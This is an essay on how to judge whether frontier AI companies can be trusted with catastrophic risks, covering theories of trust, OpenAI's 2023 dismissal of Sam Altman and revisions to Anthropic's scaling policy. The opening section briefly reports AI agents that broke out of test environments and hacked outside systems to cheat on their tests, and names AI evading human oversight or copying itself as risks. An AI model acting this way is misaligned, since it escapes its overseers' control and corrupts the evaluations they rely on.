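# Judging whether AI companies can be trusted with large risks: goodwill, integrity and responsibility

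## What it means to trust an AI company

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Their leaders say that the technology could do very great harm, and they also ask governments and the public to trust them to develop it carefully. Whether anyone should trust them depends on what responsibilities the companies have accepted and how well an outsider can tell that they will meet them.

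Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX are the four US developers that lead the field, according to *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, a September 2026 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations by Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency. SpaceX, a rocket company, is on the list because Elon Musk merged it with his AI company, xAI, in February 2026, as Condon and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale*. The AI arm was then called SpaceXAI, and in October Musk said that it would be renamed SpaceXSI, according to Chu (2026) in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. Promises from 2024 use the old name, xAI. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft signed many of the same promises as the four leaders.

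The risks at issue are misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that someone uses a model to do harm, for example to make a biological or chemical weapon or to attack the computers that run a power grid. Loss of control means that a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. According to the law firm Freshfields, 27 countries and the EU named both kinds of risk at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Their examples of "severe risks" were an AI that helps malicious people acquire biological or chemical weapons and an AI able to evade human oversight. Nguyen describes reports from the summer of 2026 of AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) that broke out of closed test environments and hacked outside systems to cheat on their tests.

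### Why the question of trust comes up

Outsiders see very little of what happens inside these companies. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), 59 researchers, including OpenAI and Google staff, complained that people outside a developer could seldom check its conduct against its published principles, or hold it to account when the two diverged. They compared the industry with aviation, where passengers rely on technologies, laws and institutions that back up a manufacturer's safety claims, not on the claims alone. AI had few such safeguards in 2020. It has more now, but Nguyen still finds that the companies know much more about the abilities and risks of their models than buyers, regulators and the public do.

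AI companies also have a financial reason to hurry. A company that releases a better model first wins customers, and every month of extra testing delays revenue. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the victims would be people who never bought anything from the company. Brundage and colleagues worried that a version of this problem affects even careful developers, who cannot tell whether their rivals are following good practice or cutting corners to get ahead. Nguyen notes that in September 2026 the heads of the four leading US labs publicly agreed that the industry should slow down enough for oversight and security to keep up.

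Law could settle some of this, as it largely does for cars and medicines. But much of the safety regime for frontier AI began as public commitments that no law required companies to make or keep.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies made a set of such promises at President Biden's invitation. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* names the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments, several of which bear directly on large risks. The companies promised to have insiders and independent experts attack their models to find weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming, with particular attention to weapons, hacking and a model's capacity to copy itself. They promised to guard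 their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. They also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, including the safety tests they had done. Other commitments were much looser, such as the promise to use AI on society's greatest challenges.

Judging whether a company broke its commitments requires attention to their exact terms. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground, and the Biden administration presented them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or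 hold the companies accountable, a gap that outside graders later tried to fill.

The promises made at Seoul ten months later went further. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen organisations, among them Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a company's published policy for testing its models for dangerous abilities and for what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic already had one, its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The Seoul text lays out how a framework should work:

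- The company sets thresholds, levels of risk that it would regard as intolerable without further protection, and explains how it chose them.
- It tests its models, before release and where appropriate during training, to see how close they come to a threshold.
- It describes the protections that will keep the risk below the threshold, such as changes to the model's behaviour or stronger security for the weights.
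- If no protection can do that, the company will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

That last item is a remarkable thing for a business to sign, but it leaves the company a lot of discretion. The company sets the thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and judges whether the remaining risk falls below them. The signatories reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change in public. They may also withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or would give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. So an outsider who reads a framework learns what the company intends, but has to take much of the rest on trust.

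### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Philosophers usually separate trust from mere reliance. Katherine Hawley, one of several philosophers discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, gives the example of relying on a shelf to hold a vase. If the shelf gives way, you are disappointed, but it would be odd to feel betrayed. Hawley thinks the difference is commitment. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and you get into the habit of eating the leftovers, you rely on the colleague, but you have no complaint if one day there are none. You would have one if the two of you had arranged to eat together. Annette Baier instead thinks that trusting people means counting on their goodwill towards you, so if someone looks after your interests only out of fear, you rely on them but do not trust them.

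Hawley's account is the easier one to apply to AI companies because their commitments are in writing. Before a company has promised anything, the public can hope that it will be careful. Once it has signed the Seoul text, people can fairly expect it to follow the text and hold a breach against it. From here on, "trust" means expecting another party to do what it has committed to do, while being open to harm if it does not.

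People tend to forget that trust involves exposure to harm. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), probably the best-known treatment of the subject in management research, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor or control it. So a good deal of cooperation involves no trust. You can work happily with a colleague you think is dishonest if a powerful manager will punish anyone who cheats you. Similarly, if inspectors enforced a strict law on an AI company, people could use its products while thinking poorly of its motives.

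Predictability does not amount to trust either. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Everyone knows what the boss will do, so nobody brings bad news. A company that always dropped its safety tests when a rival launched a product would be just as predictable, but knowing this would not make anyone feel safer.

Trustworthiness is the quality in a person or company that makes trust in them warranted. On Hawley's unusually practical account, being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments, which takes diligence in keeping promises and caution in making them. An enthusiastic company that promises more than it can deliver is untrustworthy on this account, even if it was sincere. A company could also avoid being untrustworthy by promising nothing, which is an awkward result. Hawley replies that friendships and jobs carry a commitment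 to take on further commitments, so a friend who never promises anything fails as a friend. One could argue that a company that warns of catastrophe and builds the technology anyway has a similar commitment to take on more, though how much it owes is disputed.

People also trust others *to do* particular things. Someone might trust a company to protect its model weights from theft but doubt that it would ever hold back a profitable model. "Do you trust OpenAI?" is therefore a vague question, since the answer can depend on what the company is being trusted to do.

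### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier researchers' lists of what makes someone trustworthy and reduced them to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence at the task in question, and it does not carry over from one domain to another. A brilliant analyst, for example, may be hopeless with customers. Benevolence, or goodwill, is wanting to do good to the person who relies on you, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is holding to a set of principles that the truster finds acceptable. The principles must be acceptable because otherwise a firm that consistently pursued profit above all else would score high on integrity. For AI companies, the most testable parts of integrity are keeping promises and telling the truth when doing so hurts the company. The three researchers remark in a footnote that the scheme is very old, since Aristotle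 thought that listeners judge a speaker by intelligence, character and goodwill.

The factors can vary independently, and a shortage of any one can undermine trust. The original example is a mentor at work. A skilled mentor with a spotless reputation may have no particular attachment to you, and you would then hesitate to admit your mistakes to them. A mentor who is fond of you but does not understand the company may wreck your career while trying to help.

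Weak integrity does damage of its own, which ability and goodwill do not make up for. An imaginary AI company might have the best researchers in the field at detecting whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and leaders who sincerely want to prevent a pandemic and would give up a fortune to do so. The leaders have promised not to release any model before a full round of biological tests. When a rival launches a strong model, they release theirs with the tests half done, because they honestly believe that the world is safer with their company in front. They do the same when the next rival launches. Their good intentions led them to break the promise, and a government that had planned its own precautions around the promised tests would be relying on tests that were not finished before release.

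The model has limits here because Mayer and colleagues built it for one individual trusting another inside an organisation, and deliberately excluded trust in people at large. A company with thousands of employees and changing owners differs from an individual, and it is an open question whether it can have goodwill at all. They also proposed that integrity matters most early in a relationship, because evidence of it can come from third parties, while evidence of goodwill builds up through direct dealings. Most of the public never deals directly with the people who run a frontier company. If the proposal carries over, the public should judge these companies mainly on integrity and give less weight to claims of goodwill.

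Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, distinguish trust in a technology, which rests mainly on whether it works reliably, from trust in the people and institutions behind it, which also rests on their motives and integrity. They acknowledge that the remedies they propose, such as third-party audits and the sharing of incident reports, mostly don't address motives. Auditors can establish that a company ran a test more easily than they can establish why it did so, or whether it would run the test again if the results threatened a launch.

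### Trusting too much and trusting too little

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that trust is worth having only where it is well placed, although companies and governments often speak of "building trust" as if more were better. Investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff would have been better off trusting him less. Parents who refused the MMR vaccine made the opposite mistake and exposed their own and other people's children to measles. In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill says the aim should be "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". A poll of a company's popularity can't show whether trust in it is well placed, because the respondents may have judged badly. O'Neill observes that judging well is hard because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness to fool anyone, and because modern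 institutions are opaque and rely on expertise that most of us cannot follow.

Trusting an untrustworthy company with large risks could lead to a catastrophe that no court can put right. Distrusting a trustworthy company has drawbacks too. Avin and colleagues point to the benefits that people forgo when distrust spreads from particular systems to AI as a whole. Also, if the public treats a careful developer exactly as it treats a reckless one, that developer has one less reason to take care.

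The greater the possible loss, the more confident one needs to be before relying on a company. Let p be the probability that the company will keep its word, B the benefit of relying on it if it does, and L the loss if it does not. On average, relying on the company does more good than harm only when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × L, which means p must exceed L / (B + L). That threshold is 50 per cent if the loss equals the benefit, and 99.9 per cent if the loss is 999 times the benefit. It is hard to see how statements of good intention could justify 99.9 per cent confidence.

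This calculation assumes, however, that refusing trust does no harm and leaves the world safe. If a careful company stands aside and a careless one takes its place, refusal also risks catastrophe, and the answer depends on which risk is larger. The Trump administration made a similar argument in September 2026 when, as Nguyen reports, it answered calls for a slower pace by saying that China would gain the advantage. The argument can be right in a particular case, but every company in a race can make it, including the careless ones, so it cannot by itself show which of them to trust.

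Some scholars object to treating distrust as a miscalculation. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) criticise official frameworks that treat trustworthiness as something to engineer and certify. They draw on African relational ethics, in which trust grows through long relationships of mutual respect, and they cite work arguing that communities with experience of surveillance or discrimination may rationally distrust an AI system that meets every formal standard. They write more about AI systems than about the companies that make them, but the argument applies to both. Distrust of a company may be a reasonable conclusion from how institutions have treated people like oneself, and certification does not address that history.

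In practice, the choice is rarely between full trust and none. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of parents who lend a teenager the car. They are hardly trusting the teenager if they secretly follow in a second car, but they still are if they buy extra insurance, because it limits the damage from a crash without checking on the driver. A government can likewise accept a company's word on some matters, inspect it on others, and prepare in case it has misjudged the company. The case for inspection is stronger when the risk is an engineered pandemic, because no insurance would cover the loss.

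## Whether a company can have goodwill, and whether its leaders' character shows it

People often judge whether to trust an AI company by judging its chief executive. They ask whether Sam Altman of OpenAI is honest, or whether Dario Amodei of Anthropic believes his own warnings. This approach relies on two assumptions that philosophers dispute: that trust depends on motives, and that an organisation of several thousand people has motives that can be inferred from its leader.

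### Goodwill, self-interest and commitment

The idea that trust is reliance on goodwill comes from Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody can create or look after everything they value single-handed. Health, children and reputation all need other people's help.
2. Anyone well placed to look after a thing is also well placed to damage it, and has some discretion over how to care for it.
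3. We can have many grounds for expecting no damage. Some of them, such as a person's habits or fear of punishment, have nothing to do with how that person regards us, and if they fail we are merely disappointed.
4. If we were counting on the person's goodwill and it fails, we can fairly feel let down, or even betrayed.

Trust is the kind of reliance that someone can betray, so it must be reliance on goodwill. Kant's neighbours are said to have used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed in him, but he would not have let them down.

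Baier gives the example of a shopkeeper after someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers can rely on his concern for profits to make him take precautions. They may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as this doesn't get in the way of making more money. Much of the argument about AI companies is about that qualification. Baier also points out that goodwill does not excuse everything. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because she thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly she meant it, because nobody put her in charge of the décor. An AI company that set out to remake the economy for everyone's benefit would be open to the same complaint.

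The usual objection is that we trust many people without assuming they wish us well. When you ask a stranger for directions, you expect an honest answer, and common decency would be enough to explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes how Karen Jones once defended a version of the goodwill view but gave it up because of a problem with defining "goodwill". If it means friendly feeling, the account leaves out strangers (and, one might add, every company), but if it means any decent motive, it becomes what Jones calls "a meaningless catchall".

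In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), Russell Hardin explains trust without relying on kindness. I trust you when I think you have your own reason to take my interests into account, because you want our relationship to continue and looking after my interests helps to keep it going. In Hardin's phrase, you "encapsulate" my interests in yours. The account fits ordinary commerce well. A hospital that buys an AI service can expect the supplier to guard its records, because the supplier wants the contract renewed.

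The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample to Hardin's account, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He serves their interests enough to stop them from leaving, but ignores one that they would care about a great deal if they knew his motive. He may be reliable, but the women would hardly call him trustworthy. Another problem, for large risks, is that Hardin's account covers only people the company wants to keep dealing with. Someone who has never bought anything from an AI company has no business to withdraw. A company also has less reason to consider its customers' interests if it stops caring about the future of the relationship, for example because it is about to go bankrupt or believes its next model will make its current customers unimportant.

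According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hawley holds that only commitments matter to trust, not people's motives for meeting them. Suppose the colleague with the surplus lunch is fond of you and glad to share the leftovers. You are relying on someone with goodwill, but if there are no leftovers one day, you have no grounds for complaint, because your colleague never committed to feeding you.

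That may be too relaxed. Matthew Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, describes a friend who promises to meet you in the pub and forgets, but turns up because she made the same promise to someone else in your party. She has done what she promised you, but it would be strange to count this as evidence that she keeps her word to you. Similarly, a company might promise the public a round of safety tests, forget the promise, and run the tests only because a large customer's contract requires them. Anyone who took the tests as proof of integrity would be surprised when the contract ran out and the tests stopped. Bennett therefore makes motive part of trust again, though a less demanding motive than goodwill. Trusting someone means being confident that the commitment itself will move them to act.

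### Trusting an organisation

Baier and Hawley developed their accounts for individual people, and Baier later accepted that hers could not easily cover organisations. Hawley went further in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), and tentatively concluded that we would lose very little if we stopped talking about trusting organisations and spoke only of relying on them.

Part of the case concerns statements. A person who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, and on some theories of knowledge this gives you a special reason to believe it. But staff draft a company's statement, lawyers amend it and a spokesperson reads it out, and perhaps none of them personally vouches for it. Hawley compares the result to a reading from a complex machine. We can hold the people who design, operate and maintain the machine responsible for its accuracy without supposing that anyone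 has given us their word. Doubting a press release also isn't insulting in the way that doubting a friend can be, unless it insults the people behind it.

Still, people do feel betrayed by companies, and someone who merely relies on a company isn't supposed to feel that way. Hawley thinks the feeling is better directed at the people responsible. You can resent whoever sprayed graffiti on your front door, even if you never find out who it was, but you can't resent the wind for blowing litter into your garden. You can likewise resent the unknown employees who produced a misleading report. And if everybody involved did their job properly, because the organisation exists to mislead people, you can resent whoever set it up.

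Hawley also argues that we need a notion of trustworthiness for individuals because they have no general duty to be reliable, and we have to mark out the matters in which they do. We can simply require institutions to be reliable, Hawley says, "or at least we can require this of our public institutions". This argument fits frontier AI companies badly, because they are private and many of their safety commitments are voluntary. In *Do corporations have a duty to be trustworthy?*, Kirby, Kirton and Crean (2018) discuss private companies. They deny that corporations owe trustworthiness to everybody, since a customer in a fair market can pick a more reliable supplier, but they make exceptions, including one for people who have no choice. That exception would seem to cover bystanders to a catastrophe.

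After BP's negligence in the Deepwater Horizon disaster killed 11 workers and poured oil into the Gulf of Mexico, many people were furious with BP itself. In his reply to Hawley, Bennett concedes that this may not be the sort of anger we feel towards a person who has wronged us, since BP did not mean anything personal by its negligence and a corporation cannot feel its victims' pain. Other philosophers disagree: Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess hold that a corporation can have something that functions like guilt, and Sareh Pouryousefi and Jonathan Tallant cite data on British attitudes showing that people are often angry with banks, as distinct from bankers. Bennett leaves the question open because he thinks his case doesn't depend on it.

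Bennett's evidence is that we can rely on organisations without trusting them. A corrupt politician may rely on the anti-corruption authorities to be useless, but he doesn't trust them. Someone who dislikes the profit motive in medicine may still have been happy to rely on it for a quick Covid vaccine. Bennett thinks trust also requires confidence in the organisation's commitments and in its capacity to act on them, which is missing in these cases. He thinks an organisation can have such commitments without having a mind of its own. It has to be able to take them on, as a company does when it signs a contract, and to understand them well enough to carry them out, as factory owners do with pollution limits. It also has to respond to reasons that other people give it, as a trade union does when members argue it out of a bad strategy.

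Bennett argues that trust in an institution can differ from trust in the people inside it. You can stay confident in an institution through a complete change of staff, or without knowing the name of anyone who works there. You can also think well of every employee and still expect the institution to fail because its internal dysfunction will thwart them. This second possibility should worry anyone who judges an AI company by how thoughtful its researchers seem.

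He also disputes the comparison with a machine, using the example of a factory that may be polluting a town's water. A resident could believe the owner's public statements, study the figures the owner files with the regulator, or test the waste water. For a model that might help someone make a pathogen, the equivalents are the company's assurance that the model is safe, the company's published test results, and tests by somebody else. The factory's owner could choose its public statements to mislead, but it doesn't choose what is in the water. Most people don't have the time or training to go beyond the assurance, so it matters to them whether the company is the kind that tells the truth, whatever we call that quality.

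Bennett seems right that some difference between trust and reliance remains. Even so, his view and Hawley's would lead an investigator to examine much the same things: who inside the company makes the decisions, what they gain or lose by them, and what happens to an employee who objects. If a company can have goodwill at all, it must consist in giving weight to outsiders' interests when deciding what to do, even when that costs the company money. Kirby and colleagues similarly define a trustworthy corporation as one with "a robust disposition to fulfil its commitments" that also gives others rational grounds for relying on it.

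Kirby and colleagues' account of the LIBOR scandal shows that a leader's intentions may have little to do with whether a company keeps its commitments. Several banks had committed to accurately report the interest rates on loans between banks. In this account, management never decided to break that commitment. Individual rate-setters colluded with traders who stood to profit from false figures, but management had designed the internal checks that failed to stop them. Knowing the chief executive's character would have been little help in predicting this.

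### Two companies that behave alike

Two hypothetical AI companies, Alder and Birch, test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and delay the release to fix any problems they find. Alder does this because its leaders care about the people who might die, and Birch because its lawyers have warned that skipping the tests could lead to ruinous lawsuits. As long as nothing changes, the public is equally safe with either company.

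An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry gives a close parallel, an employer who treats women well only because he fears legal sanctions. Many philosophers would call him predictable but not trustworthy. Bennett thinks good conduct is worth more when it comes from commitment. He would rather a party carried out its manifesto because it believed in it than because it feared a backlash. He may be right, but if the danger is an epidemic, having the tests done matters far more than the comfort of knowing that somebody means well, and the motive matters mainly because it helps predict conduct.

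Some arithmetic shows where the predictions differ. Say that testing costs a company C, mostly in delayed sales, and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by r. Let D be the damages that the company would have to pay after a catastrophe, and H the harm to everyone else. Birch tests if r × D is greater than C. Alder also counts the harm to others, at some weight w, so it tests if r × (D + w × H) is greater than C. Now put in some invented figures:

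- C, the cost of testing, is $50 million.
- r is one in a thousand.
- D is $100 billion and H is $10 trillion.
- w is 0.01, so Alder treats a dollar of harm to other people like a cent of its own money.

Testing is then worth $100 million to Birch and $200 million to Alder, and both of them test.

Suppose that a legislature caps damages at $10 billion. Testing is now worth only $10 million to Birch, which stops testing, but it is still worth $110 million to Alder, which continues. The same would happen if a court ruled that developers are not liable for what their users do, or if Birch worked out that nobody could trace an epidemic back to its model. Even without any change in the law, a company cannot pay more than it has, so any harm beyond the point of bankruptcy adds nothing to its fear of lawsuits.

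Kirby and colleagues give Ford as a real example of a company that made this kind of calculation. By their account, Ford's president and board knew that the fuel tank of the Pinto, a compact car, often ruptured when another car hit it from behind. They launched the car anyway, after an analysis suggested that sales would bring in more than lawsuits would cost. They misjudged this, and the company ended up with forty court cases and hundreds of millions of dollars to pay. How well the fear of lawsuits protects people therefore depends on how accurately the company forecasts them.

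If a rival launched a strong model under the original law, the delay would cost $500 million, and neither company would test. Alder would care as much as before, but its rate of one cent in the dollar would no longer be enough; it would need a little over four cents. The shopkeeper in Baier's example had a similar limit. An outsider convinced that a company has goodwill would therefore still need to know how much it has, and statements of values don't give a figure.

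Birch could become the safer of the two after a change of leaders or owners. If Alder's concern for the public belongs mainly to its founders, the company may lose it when they leave, or when investors replace them with someone who will put meeting deadlines first. Birch's next chief executive will get the same advice from the same lawyers. For Alder's concern to last, the company has to build it into something that doesn't depend on particular people, such as its rules about who can stop a launch.

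But someone has to keep Birch afraid, and courts, investigators and inspectors all cost money. Bennett also cites arguments by Onora O'Neill and C. Thi Nguyen that close monitoring can damage an institution's work by rewarding dishonesty or by discouraging valuable things that are hard to justify in public. These are reasons to prefer Alder, but in ordinary times one can't tell which company it is. Kirby and colleagues note that keeping an unenforceable commitment reveals more about a company than keeping an enforceable one, which may reveal little because the company could hardly have done otherwise. Even a promise that no court would enforce may not count as unenforceable, since strikes, protests and pressure from large investors can hold a company to it.

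### OpenAI and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI is the hard case because so much evidence about its chief executive, Sam Altman, has come out and people draw such different conclusions from it. The company began in 2015 as a non-profit, and in 2023 a non-profit board still controlled the business and could dismiss Altman. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's (2026) investigation for the *New Yorker*, recounts that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, sent secret memos to three fellow board members that autumn. The four had been discussing for weeks whether Altman and his second-in-command, Greg Brockman, were fit to run the company. Sutskever had once been friends with both men and had officiated at Brockman's wedding.

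On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. It said in its announcement that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Over the next few days more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Sutskever also signed it. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

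The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review Altman's firing, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, though not the full report. The firm had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, and had fired Altman because of a breakdown of trust between them, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board declared its confidence in Altman, who said he should have handled a dispute with one of the former directors with more grace and care.

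This was good news for Altman, but a chief executive can be less than candid without his conduct requiring dismissal, and the summary does not settle whether the old board's complaint was accurate. Helen Toner, a director who left, said in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, and that it had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Bret Taylor, the new chair, answered that the review had found no safety concerns behind the dismissal and that almost all the staff had wanted Altman back. Both points are fair, but neither has much bearing on whether Altman was candid with the board.

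Farrow and Marantz covered the same ground and much more in 2026. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, they interviewed more than 100 people, reviewed previously undisclosed internal memos and obtained over 200 pages of other documents. Sutskever wrote some of the memos, and Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, wrote others. The reporters wrote that the memos amounted to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). Altman gave them numerous interviews, which Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) counted to his credit, and AI Directory reported that he later replied in a blog post.

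Sutskever and Amodei both went on to found companies that compete with OpenAI, so they have an interest in its chief executive looking bad, and it is difficult to know how far to discount their accounts for that. But they compiled the memos while they still worked there, and Sutskever's were for fellow directors, which makes the memos better evidence than anything either man might say about a competitor today. The investigation did not find a single decisive act. There is "no smoking gun", according to the description of a podcast episode about it, *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, which rests the case on how persistent the allegations have been. That persistence is stronger evidence if the witnesses are independent of one another than if many of them are repeating the same few stories, and a reader has no easy way to tell which is true.

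Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued Altman and the company in 2024, alleging that they had abandoned the charitable purpose for which he had given them money. OpenAI replied that Musk had himself wanted to turn it into a business under his control and was now trying to slow down a rival. *Musk v. Altman* ended in May 2026 because Musk had brought his claims after the legal time limit. The court did not decide whether anyone had broken a promise to him, so the outcome neither vindicates Altman nor implies that he would have lost if Musk had sued in time.

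### From the leader to the company

If the harshest accounts of Altman are accurate, then on Hawley's view it would make sense to distrust him, as one of the operators of the machine, even if it makes no sense to distrust OpenAI itself. But to predict from this how OpenAI will handle a dangerous model, one also has to assume that someone who misleads colleagues about office politics is likely to mislead the public about a safety test, that the decision would be Altman's, and that nobody else could stop it.

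In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out. He returned with a friendlier board and a workforce that had publicly taken his side. This is evidence that he would be hard to stop, so his character probably matters more to what OpenAI does than the formal powers of company boards would suggest.

The same week shows how little a leader's sincerity can achieve. The old directors may have been entirely sincere in thinking that the company's mission required them to dismiss Altman, but the employees and the largest investor overruled them in less than a week. Loyalty to Altman was surely part of the reason, but the crisis had also put a planned sale of the employees' shares in doubt. A chief executive who wanted to hold back a very profitable model might face the same opposition from employees and investors, and would also have to contend with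 competitors, as Alder did. So even a critic who accepts that Amodei is sincere can reasonably doubt how Anthropic would act under such pressure.

Conversely, a company whose leader nobody trusts may behave carefully for years if its insurers insist on tests, its engineers would resign over a reckless launch and a regulator can fine it. Birch, for example, would still run its tests under the original law even if its chief executive were thoroughly cynical.

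In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, writes that he would not want Altman to decide alone whether to release a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack. He wants some outside review of Altman's decisions. This seems sensible, but the argument hardly needs Altman's failings, because even an honest chief executive can misread a test result, or retire and leave the decision to somebody worse.

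A leader's honesty bears directly on large risks because it affects what overseers are told. Outsiders learn about a company's unreleased models mostly from the company. OpenAI's old board complained that Altman had been less than candid with the directors who oversaw him, and regulators and the public are easier to mislead than directors because they see less of the company. If the complaint was accurate, it is a reason to give less weight to OpenAI's assurances when nobody else can check them, but a much weaker reason to expect the company to skip a test that its customers and staff are watching for.

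## Integrity: when a changed safety promise is a broken one

Frontier AI companies often rewrite their safety policies, and when a new version is weaker than the old one, somebody usually accuses the company of breaking a promise. The accusation is sometimes right, but a company can depart from its word in several ways, and some reflect worse on its integrity than others.

Suppose a company promises a full round of biological tests before every release. It might run the tests, announce well ahead of a release that it is dropping some of them, delete the promise from its website without telling anyone, or leave the promise up and release a model untested.

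If a company runs the safety tests it promised, that is evidence that it will keep other promises that are about as hard to keep. But a company that has run the tests five times, when they took a week, has not shown what it would do if they took six months and a rival had just launched a better model.

A company that openly revises a safety promise gives people who relied on it time to make other plans, and has to admit something unflattering. It deserves credit for that, but giving notice does not cancel a promise. If you offer a friend your car for Saturday and tell her on Thursday that she can't have it, you have been honest with her, but you have still broken your promise unless she releases you from it. Whether the company has broken its word therefore largely depends on whether it made a promise or only described its plans. Either way, an observer can expect it to drop other commitments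 that become as hard to keep, especially if it made the revision just before the original commitment would have become difficult.

When a company changes a safety promise without announcing it, people go on relying on a promise that no longer exists. Not announcing the change suggests that the company expected them to object, although the cause can also be careless editing. Outsiders then have to check everything the company publishes against old copies.

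Whether an outright breach is worse than any of these depends on what the company did and whether it admitted it. Anthropic (2026), on its page of policy updates, lists four ways in which it fell short of its own rules in their first year, including finishing a round of tests three days late. That broke a promise, but it matters much less than quietly deleting an important one would.

### What Anthropic promised about pausing

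The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) modeled its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level set out the protections required for models that posed a given degree of danger. Anthropic put its then-current model, Claude 2, at ASL-2, meaning that it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to help an attacker much. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive unaided. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

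Under this procedure, Anthropic would test a model for the next level's abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power. It would set the tests to go off before the model was dangerous. If a model set them off and the next level's protections weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and check for a false alarm. If the alarm was real, it would not resume training until the protections were in place. If the model had already passed into the next level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

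Anthropic summed this up in bold type, saying it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures fell behind. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement to the British government, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

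Anthropic reserved the right to change the policy with its board's approval, and said it expected most changes to be incremental. In a footnote, it said that other companies' dangerous models should not count when it decided which level its own model belonged to, because counting them would invite a "race to the bottom". The main exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards imminent global catastrophe, in which Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially.

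Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that version 2, in October 2024, made the exception much wider. The wording is in footnote 17 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last edition of version 2. If another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", since its own model would then add only a little to the risk. If it did, it would have to admit how large the overall risk was and press the US government to act. So the pledge was conditional from 2024, but readers had to reach the footnote to learn this, because the opening lines still described a "public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate protection.

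### Smaller changes before the large one

Version 2 also dropped Anthropic's promise to arrange its finances around a possible pause. The company's change log lists other revisions to its procedural commitments in that version but not this one, so anyone who read only the log would have missed it. Anthropic kept a promise to rehearse pausing, so perhaps somebody thought of the change as tidying up, but a company needs money to sustain a long pause.

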